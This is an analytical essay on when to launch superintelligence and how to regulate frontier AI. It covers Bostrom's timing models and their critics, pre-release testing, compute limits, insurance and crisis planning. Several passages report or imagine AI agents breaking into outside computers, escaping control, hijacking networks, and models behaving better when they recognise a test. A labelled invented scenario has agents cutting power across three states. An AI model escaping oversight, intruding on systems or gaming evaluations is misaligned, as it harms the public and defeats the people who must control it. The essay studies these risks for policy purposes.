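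Counting future generations has a much larger effect, because extinction would prevent all later lives, while a year's delay would prevent few or none. If ten people would live in the future for each person alive today, the reduction in extinction risk needed to offset a year's delay falls to about 0.07 percentage points, even if AI would end all deaths. With a thousand future people for each living one, it is less than 0.001 percentage points.

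### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out when launching superintelligence would be best for people who are already alive. He compares the launch to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it, since everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk.

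His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance of survival is above 40/1,400, so the risk of extinction could be as high as 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

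But nobody has to choose between now and never. In the next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people keep dying of other causes. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400, or about 0.07%), and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks. Beyond this point, existing people would lose more expected years to ordinary deaths by waiting another month than they would gain from the added safety. The table lists the waits from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and the launch threshold calculated from the formula.

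| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait before launching is unnecessary if safety progress is very fast and nearly useless if it is very slow. Someone facing a 50% risk of extinction should therefore launch immediately if research reduces the risk by only 1% a year.

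Much of the apparent urgency in these results comes from a simplified death rate. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Only about 0.73% of people die in a year, because most deaths come late in life. If the same formula uses that rate and risk falls by 10% a year, the launch threshold drops from 19% to about 6%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to nearly 12 years. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged during the wait, but even at 1% a year the best wait would be between eight and nine years.

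In Bostrom's later versions, the same eight-month wait grows to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the year before, because centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. Adding a moderate dislike of gambling with one's life brings the wait back up to 1.1 years.

### When a pause should come

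Bostrom advises developing AGI quickly, then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system. They could then test it under controlled conditions, study its failures and use it to help with the research.

In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then at 25% a year for another year. Over those 16 months it drops by almost half, for example from 20% to 10.5%. The rate of decline then slows to either 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that. If AGI were available today and the five-year rate were 5%, the best pause would be 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a starting risk of 80%.

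This reasoning can even favour speeding up. In one scenario AGI is five years away and the present risk is 20%. If people could choose the pace, the best plan in the model would be to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have. This result depends on the assumption that safety research goes faster with the finished system. The assumption has some support, since researchers can study real failures only in real models. But the UK AI Security Institute finds that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so some of the expected progress may not arrive. The plan also requires the pause to happen, and a developer that hurries towards AGI with only a few months' lead may not be able to stop for 1.3 years.

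Bostrom also considers the case where people don't know how dangerous the system is. They should launch soon if it keeps passing safety tests and wait if it keeps failing. In the scenario with AGI available today, such tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. The improvement is small because the tests he imagines are infrequent and cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The model leaves out AI systems that recognise a test and behave better during it.

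He does not recommend any particular policy. Pausing too early could make people less willing to pause later, and a ban with a military exemption could move AI development to the armed forces. He finds it more attractive for a leading company to pause and work on safety until a rival catches up, because such a pause ends on its own and needs no new authority to enforce it. A government moratorium could last longer but carries a greater risk of becoming permanent.

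### Whose lives should count?

Many of Bostrom's critics object that his paper leaves out future generations. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this especially troubling because Bostrom's earlier work helped establish that the far future matters enormously. Bostrom's paper is open about leaving them out, but Haggstrom fears that policymakers will remember its conclusion without the assumption behind it.

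In the discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that he does not hold this view as his whole ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that it helps to examine the parts one at a time. He added that governments spend far more on the present population than on distant generations. A critic replied that valuing future people less is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. The critic's argument is stronger, because governments plan nuclear waste storage for centuries ahead, which would make little sense if they gave future people no weight.

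Even modest concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. Another commenter reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to help those generations exist. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Those people could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

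*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk from launching superintelligence with the risk that something else destroys humanity first. Delay is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work improves humanity's chance of survival more than a year of other dangers reduces it. Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the best wait is about 29 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1%. If that chance is 1% a year, the best wait is about eight years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk. Counting future generations does not always justify a ban, because humanity may face other dangers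 that superintelligence could reduce.

### Consent and fairness

Haggstrom also doubts that most people want the bargain in Bostrom's model. He expects that an average person would reject a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, but he says in the online exchange that one can study people's interests without deciding who should make the choice. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it does not give a company the right to act on the result.

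According to Bostrom, old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. So he thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. But people also care about others. One reader of Piper's essay had thought about the question while their wife was dying and still favoured caution.

Another objection starts from a footnote in Bostrom's paper, which says the risk can also be read as the share of humanity that dies at launch. The simplest model then treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would accept killing 97% of people, and a critic in the discussion argues that the gamble is even worse because it would probably leave no survivors to have children. Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when life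 expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people deliberately may be wrong in a way that allowing risky progress is not. But if a rise in average life expectancy does not make a gamble acceptable, the 97% limit cannot settle whether to launch.

Averages also don't show who benefits. Suppose only one person in ten could get treatment that extended life to 1,400 years, while the rest kept their 40. Average life expectancy would be 176 years. Launching would raise the average at any risk below 77%, even though any risk would leave the other nine worse off.

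Bostrom also gives little attention in his models to other ways of achieving long lives. Specialised AI or ordinary research might slow ageing without superintelligence, and he agrees that this would justify waiting longer. In the scenario where AGI is available today at a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates immediately fall to those of healthy young people. If people also discount the future by only 1.5% a year, it grows to 14.9 years. But the main results include no estimate of how likely such a breakthrough is.

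### Jones on growth and the value of wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studied a version of this choice in which AI mainly makes people richer. Society chooses how many years to use AI. In his main example, consumption grows by 10% in each of those years, but each year also carries a 1% chance of extinction. Both the extra growth and the danger end when society stops using AI.

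Jones measures the value of a year of life in multiples of a year's consumption, and starts with a value of about six. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but puts 1% of life's value at risk. It is worth continuing while

0.10 > 0.01 × v,

where v is the value of a year of life. Society should therefore stop when v reaches 10. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to live for and less need of extra money. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

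| Value of extra consumption | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling adds the same amount of wellbeing | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |

For the same technology, with the same growth and danger, the justified risk of extinction is one in three on one view of how much extra wealth is worth and one in 25 on the other. Economists can study how people trade money against risk, but few people have become 55 times richer, so that evidence may not show which view is right for gains this large.

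Longer life changes the result because extra years do not lose value as extra spending does. On the second view of wealth, even unlimited consumption would raise the value of a year of life only from six units to seven, which would justify a single gamble with a risk of at most 1/7, or 14%. Suppose AI also doubled people's remaining lives from 40 years to 80. The total value would then rise from 40 × 6 to 80 × 7 units, and the largest acceptable risk would be 57%. Bostrom summarises Jones as finding that falling death rates greatly increase the total risk that society should tolerate. Someone who expects AI to bring mostly wealth should therefore accept far less danger than someone who expects it to bring long and healthy lives, and the medical evidence so far does not settle which expectation is right.

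Jones's basic model is less useful for deciding when to start using AI. It assumes that the yearly risk stays constant, so waiting for better safety research has no benefit in the model. It also assumes that people can remove the danger by no longer using AI, which would be impossible if a misaligned system had already escaped.

### Slower adoption when mistakes may be irreversible

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that might cause a disaster. Each industry can become more productive by switching to the technology, but nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen. If it does, some industries that switched may be unable to switch back.

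Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that the best policy lets adoption spread gradually, because each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe. Private companies tend to adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. They also find that if the possible damage is large and increases with the technology's power, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because an industry that cannot switch back would be stuck with something more harmful.

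An invented example shows why irreversibility matters. A technology has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it would earn an industry 10 a year for 20 years. If it is unsafe, adopting it causes a loss of 50 when the industry can switch back and 500 when it cannot. A two-year trial elsewhere would reveal whether it is safe.

| | Adopt now | Wait for the trial |
|---|---|---|
| The industry can switch back | 175 | 162 |
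| The industry cannot switch back | 130 | 162 |

Waiting is better when a mistake would be permanent, even though adopting now has a positive expected value in both rows and would pass a simple comparison of benefits and risks. A hospital that no longer has enough radiologists to work without AI is closer to the second row than the first.

Waiting is valuable only if people learn something in the meantime, and they may discover some faults only by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman also model disasters that society survives and learns from. Nobody could learn from extinction afterward, so the evidence would have to come from tests and smaller failures. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that a regulator must also have some idea of the possible damage before it happens.

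### When fear exaggerates the risk

Carpenter and colleagues ask what happens if regulators greatly overestimate the expected harm of a catastrophe. They call an event a "red line" if its expected harm would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI. An exaggerated scenario is most likely to count as a red line early on, when analysts have examined few others and one frightening story has a large effect on the total.

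They suggest having one group write detailed scenarios and a second group with insurance experience estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Insurers who did not invent a scenario have less reason to defend it and can conclude that it is very unlikely.

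This work concerns imagined disasters, but a real one creates a similar problem. Analysts ordinarily estimate the frequency of disasters by dividing their number by the years of observation, so one disaster in ten years gives a rate of 10% a year. But with only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from once in 400 years to more than once every two years. A frightened government might choose a figure near the top of that range. A disaster may justify raising the estimate of the danger, but a single event is little evidence of how much to raise it.

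Suppose that after a disaster a government believes a year's delay will cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points, but the true figure is 0.2. The delay would save an expected 16 million lives by reducing that risk. If AI would have prevented all 60 million yearly deaths, the delay would lead to far more deaths than it prevented. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of them, the delay would still save lives on balance, despite the government's tenfold overestimate.

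Underestimating the danger is just as possible. Carpenter and colleagues' main result is that analysts who consider only past events will underestimate it, because they leave out everything that has not happened yet. Before a disaster, this error tends to lead to too little caution. Afterwards, governments may prepare for a repeat of the last disaster and still overlook a different one.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

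People can disagree about delay solely because they expect different things to happen, or solely because they disagree about what matters.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | How much the answer can matter |
|---|---|---|
| How fast would delay reduce the risk? | Fact | With a 50% risk, Bostrom's basic model favours no wait if it falls by 1% a year, and 9.4 years if it falls by 10% |
| How many deaths would AI prevent that other research would not? | Fact | The break-even point is 0.73 points for all deaths and 0.07 for a tenth |
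| How likely is humanity to destroy itself without superintelligence? | Fact | By Binder's rule, the example wait is 29 years at 0.1% a year and eight at 1% |
| Do people who do not yet exist count? | Value | The wait in the same example is eight months in Bostrom's basic model and 29 years by Binder's rule |
| How much is extra wealth worth to people who are already rich? | Both | Jones's example allows 40 years of AI use or 4.5 |
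| May some people take this risk on behalf of everyone? | Value | Someone who answers no would require consent whatever the expected benefits |

People sometimes mistake a disagreement about facts for one about values. Someone who opposes delay may seem indifferent to future generations but actually believe that a pause would only help a less careful developer, while a supporter of a long delay may seem indifferent to the sick but expect specialised AI to find most of the cures. Evidence could change either belief.

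For people who count only those alive today, the case for delay depends mostly on how much safer each year of waiting would make the eventual launch, which nobody has measured. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace covers what models can do, and there is no comparable figure for how quickly research is reducing the chance that a superintelligent model would escape control. People who give full weight to future generations need less precision, because even a tiny reduction in that chance would justify a year's delay, but they still need to know that the delay would reduce it at all.

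## Can rules keep most of the benefit?

Most of the medical benefits researchers have measured come from existing AI tools, while the worst dangers come from models companies are still developing. Rules could therefore slow the development of new frontier models and leave hospitals' tools alone, as several proposals try to do.

| Option | What it restricts | What it leaves free | Who enforces it | How it can fail |
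|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Release of frontier models that fail | Smaller models and approved ones | A government agency, or testers it licenses | The harm happens during development |
| Evaluators inside companies, with shared standards | Careless training and unchecked speed | Training at an agreed pace | Evaluators report, but governments must act | Nobody acts on the reports |
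| Fixed shares of computing power | Building stronger models | Use of existing models | Auditors inside companies | Companies mislabel their work |
| Only older models may help with AI research | AI speeding up its own development | Public use of new models | Auditors inside companies | "AI research" is hard to define |
| A limit on each company's estimated risk | Work that assessors judge too dangerous | Work with good evidence of safety | Independent assessors and the government | The estimates are wrong or political |
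| Stronger defences | Very little, apart from orders for dangerous DNA | Nearly all AI development | Health and security agencies | Attackers move faster |
| Compulsory insurance | Frontier development without cover | Work that an insurer accepts | Insurers, under a law | Insurers misjudge the risk or cannot pay |

### Testing before release

Amodei proposed the aviation-style version in June 2026. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more than a set amount of compute to a qualified outside tester. The tester would assess the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei would limit this power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

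Hospitals could keep using approved models, and a company with a small model for reading scans would need no test. A developer whose model failed could repair it and try again, as Boeing did with the 737 Max.

However, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before there was any release to block. A model might also recognise the official test and behave well. Nobody can reverse a release once people have copied the weights. A threshold of 10^26 operations would also have exempted most of the Claude models released in 2026, going by the account Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave in December. Testing before release works best against misuse by customers, because that danger begins when customers get access.

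### Slowing the research itself

By September, Amodei (2026) was asking for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, who would examine both its training methods and its finished products. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. The last step would be agreements with authoritarian governments, and these agreements would face the same problems as any AI treaty.

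Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well. Their work would include alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to show the faults that researchers now need to study.

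Evaluators can report a dangerous training run but cannot stop it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments and testing, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

According to the AI Futures Project, the simplest way for the American government to slow its own AI companies is a temporary pause during which they must use all their computing power to serve customers. The government could order this with little preparation, but companies might stockpile training data beforehand, and engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

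A longer-lasting rule might reserve 70% of each company's computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for building stronger models. Auditors often cannot distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish whatever they did with the safety share. A company would then gain little by mislabeling its work, because its rivals would get the results too. But researchers might avoid using their company's best code in experiments they had to publish, which would make the results less useful.

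Alternatively, companies could wait at least nine months after training a model before using it to help with AI research. The public would probably get each new model before it helped to build its successor, so outsiders would have time to find faults. This rule has the largest effect when AI is improving fastest, so anyone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development should expect the rule to slow progress only a little.

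The AI Futures Project would ideally have independent assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and have the government limit that chance to, for example, 1% a month. A company with good evidence of safety could move quickly. But three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk for 17 months would together create a risk of

1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 40%.

In the project's illustration, American rules alone might achieve roughly 40%, versus 75% at full speed. By comparison, the American aviation regulator's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight-hour.

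Companies could also press assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of computing power are cruder but a better place to start, because they apply equally to every frontier company and so are harder to abuse. The AI Futures Project recommends starting a trial now in which companies devote 5% to 20% of their computing power to published safety research.

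Hospitals could keep using existing models under all of these rules, and reserving computing power for customers might make the models cheaper to use. But the rules would delay treatments that need more capable AI.

### Stronger defences

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published 23 recommendations in August 2026 in response to the AI employees' letter. It recommends slowing automated AI research only if the danger passes a threshold that experts have set in advance. Companies would then move staff and computing power to safety research, defences or new applications of existing AI. The institute does not think the evidence justifies this yet.

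For now, it favours measures that would be useful even if AI never automates its own research. oliviahelens, who helped write the biological recommendations, describes them in a post. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their customers and orders. The government would spend $80 million a year looking for unfamiliar germs in wastewater, travellers and clinics. It would also stockpile respirators, keep vaccine and drug factories ready, and fund trials of ultraviolet light that cleans indoor air.

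These measures would help against natural pandemics too, and they would barely slow AI development. But factories and stockpiles take years to build, while AI may quickly give attackers the knowledge they lack. Better biological defences would also do little to stop a misaligned AI system from attacking computer networks.

The same post says Anthropic at first blocked its Fable model from answering any biology question, but has since used better filters to cut refusals and transfers to a weaker model by about 85%. A rule that required effective protection, without specifying a total block, would have allowed this improvement.

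### Insurance as a form of regulation

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect a company, charge it more for careless work or refuse to insure it. Insurance can also make a company less careful because the insurer will pay for the damage, a problem known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when inspections and prices reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it.

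Insurance can help most when a company could not pay for the damage it might cause. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could cause a $500 billion disaster, and a $1 billion safeguard would lower the chance of that disaster by one percentage point. The safeguard would save society an expected $5 billion. It would save the company only $0.5 billion, because bankruptcy limits its loss, so the company would skip it. An insurer liable for $200 billion would save an expected $2 billion, so it would want to require the safeguard as a condition of cover.

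Trout proposes compulsory insurance only for the catastrophic risks of a few major developers. One specialised insurer would provide it, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Each developer would then want the others to be careful, because it would help pay for their accidents. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

Trout works for a company that insures AI, and so has a financial interest in the idea. Insurers also have few past AI disasters to base prices on. Insurance could make companies more careful about disasters that society would survive, but no payment could compensate for extinction.

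### Who writes the rules and who loses from them

AI companies are already drafting the rules they would have to follow. The White House Accord lets them develop their own standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. OpenAI has also published *A blueprint for a federal framework*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks, depend on conditions it does not state.

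Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance. That motive is possible, but the same rules would let the government block Anthropic's models. A company's motives for proposing a test matter less than its influence over the tester. A government could reduce that influence by assigning testers and paying them from a fee on all frontier developers.

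Antitrust law limits what companies can agree to without the government. Competitors who agree to delay their products may be acting as a cartel, even if they sincerely believe the products are dangerous. Agreeing on how to test for biological risks is easier to defend, because it does not restrict what anyone sells. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A law that set the pace for every company would remove much of this problem, and courts and voters could challenge it more easily than a private agreement.

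The objection about China is harder to answer. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* newspaper called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, so American rules alone could gain about that much time. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, estimate about six months. The United States could speed up again if China came close, but it would then have less time for safety work.

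Racing might not preserve the lead either, because American companies cannot yet reliably protect their models from theft by a foreign state. A slower pace could help them improve security before they build more dangerous models. Chinese companies also face rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes regulations from 2023 that require many public AI services to pass a security assessment before release. But these rules mainly address content and ordinary security, so they may do little to slow dangerous research.

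Fixed costs would hurt small developers most. A $20 million audit would take 0.2% of revenue from a company earning $10 billion, but 20% from one earning $100 million. A compute threshold would exempt most small companies at first, but as algorithms improved, regulators would have to lower it and test more of these companies. Setting fees in proportion to revenue would reduce the burden, but it would not make it easier for a company to withdraw a model after publishing its weights. For companies that publish open weights, the test before release matters most, and regulators might reasonably make it stricter.

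### Why write the rules before a disaster?

After a disaster, politicians have to act quickly, and the easiest measures to explain may be the bluntest. The Institute for Progress fears "draconian" responses such as a ban on AI data centres, which would slow dangerous research but also deny new computing power to medicine or defence. People who write rules beforehand have time to hear from hospitals and small companies. They also do not know which company will cause the disaster, so they have less reason to punish or protect it.

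Many emergency powers also take time to prepare. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) listed 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis, such as cutting off a model's computing power. They rated 13 of these against imagined crises involving biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and the seizure of power. Governments could generally improvise only one of the 13 in time. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, so a government that had prepared only half might still fail.

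The study was a small pilot. The research team assigned the ratings itself and rated each item at most twice, so the exact counts mean little. But its main recommendations would take little to carry out. Governments should decide now which body would lead in each kind of crisis, and check whether officials can reach the right people at AI companies and in allied governments.

There is a case for waiting to regulate. Amodei says that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless work and missed the most important dangers. British officials made a similar mistake with pandemics. Influenza topped their list of risks from 2008 to 2020, according to Mengesha and colleagues, but they did not plan for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19. These examples support preparing powers that would be useful in many crises, and revising the plan whenever agreed warning signs appear, more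 than they support having no plan.

Promises are a poor substitute for rules, because competition can lead companies to abandon them. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone.

### What a prepared response would contain

China already has a general emergency system that it could adapt for AI. Its emergency law covers prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators also require frontier developers to decide in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger which safeguards. China's current guidance on AI emergencies mostly covers managing incidents at AI services, and the framework that covers loss of control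 is not binding.

A plan needs agreed triggers, so officials don't spend the first days arguing about whether there is an emergency. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. But the Institute for Progress says neither law would have made OpenAI disclose the July break-in. A better trigger would include any case where an AI system enters outside computers without permission, even if nobody is hurt. One named official should be able to act on reasonable suspicion for a few days while experts check the evidence.

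That official would need the power to halt a specific system, including by ordering cloud companies to cut off the computers it runs on. Targeted restrictions are possible. In early 2026, Chinese regulators quickly restricted an AI agent called OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies after it spread through the country's companies and local governments. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, lead the response to AI crises. The Institute for Progress proposes that CAISI receive at least $84 million a year and be allowed to place staff inside frontier companies.

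The investigators should be independent of both the developer and the regulator, since either may have made mistakes. They would need immediate access to the model's records. Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" investigations, which look for causes without punishing the people involved, so that employees speak honestly. Courts could still award victims compensation in separate proceedings. As in aviation, investigators should send urgent findings to the developer's rivals, whose models may have the same fault.

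To protect medical uses during a halt, officials would list the AI systems that hospitals depend on and make sure a safe version could keep running on isolated computers. The protection should cover particular uses, such as reading scans, rather than whole models, because otherwise a developer could avoid the halt by selling a dangerous model to one hospital.

Emergency restrictions need a date for review. A general pause might end after 90 days unless officials published reasons to renew it, but the system that caused the disaster would stay off until it passed a new test. Careful companies would know when they could resume, and the developer at fault could not just wait for the deadline.

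### An invented disaster, with and without a plan

Every event and number in this example is invented. In January 2028, an American company is testing agents based on an unreleased model. The agents escape and look for more computing power. They break into several electricity companies and disable the control systems, which cuts off power across three states during a severe cold spell. Each day without power kills 500 people. Hospitals throughout the country use an older model from the same company to help with diagnosis.

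Suppose first that the government has no plan. The company spends a day trying to decide whether its agents are responsible and whether it has to tell anyone. Three government agencies each expect another to take charge. On the fourth day, the president orders every frontier model in the country offline, and engineers restore power at the end of the fifth. The order also shuts down the hospitals' model. Many hospitals have too few specialists to manage without it, and an extra 30 patients die each week for the 20 weeks it takes officials to grant an exemption.

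Congress then bans all frontier training, with no end date. Prosecutors open a case, and the company's employees, on their lawyers' advice, stop talking. It takes 14 months to discover that the agents escaped through a fault in testing software that two other companies also use. Those companies keep testing the models they have already trained, and there is a 20% chance of a similar disaster before anyone finds the fault.

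Now suppose Congress passed an emergency law in 2027. The break-in itself triggers the law, so the company calls CAISI that evening. CAISI orders the company to shut down the agents and orders the cloud companies to cut off the agents' computers. Engineers restore power at the end of the second day. Hospitals lose their diagnostic model for one week while inspectors check it, then run it on isolated computers. All frontier companies pause new training for 90 days but continue to serve customers.

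Investigators receive the records on the third day and find the fault within six weeks. The other two companies repair their software, which cuts to 5% the chance of another such disaster over the 14 months. After 90 days, companies that have made the repair resume training. The model behind the escaped agents stays shut down.

| Invented deaths | No plan | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| During the power cut | 2,500 | 1,000 |
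| From the loss of hospital AI | 600 | 30 |
| Expected from another disaster | 20% × 2,500 = 500 | 5% × 1,000 = 50 |
| Total | 3,600 | 1,080 |

About 60% of the difference comes from shutting down the agents sooner, which depends on finding and reaching them. If the agents had copied their model to computers abroad, CAISI's order might not have shortened the power cut at all. The total with a plan would then be 2,655 deaths, which is still lower than without one because hospitals kept their model and investigators found the fault.

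A plan's false alarms could also cause harm. If each one took the diagnostic model away from hospitals for a week, 84 false alarms would cause 2,520 deaths, as many as the plan prevented in this disaster. The table also omits the effects of the training ban. Any cure that needed more capable AI would have to wait until Congress repealed the ban.
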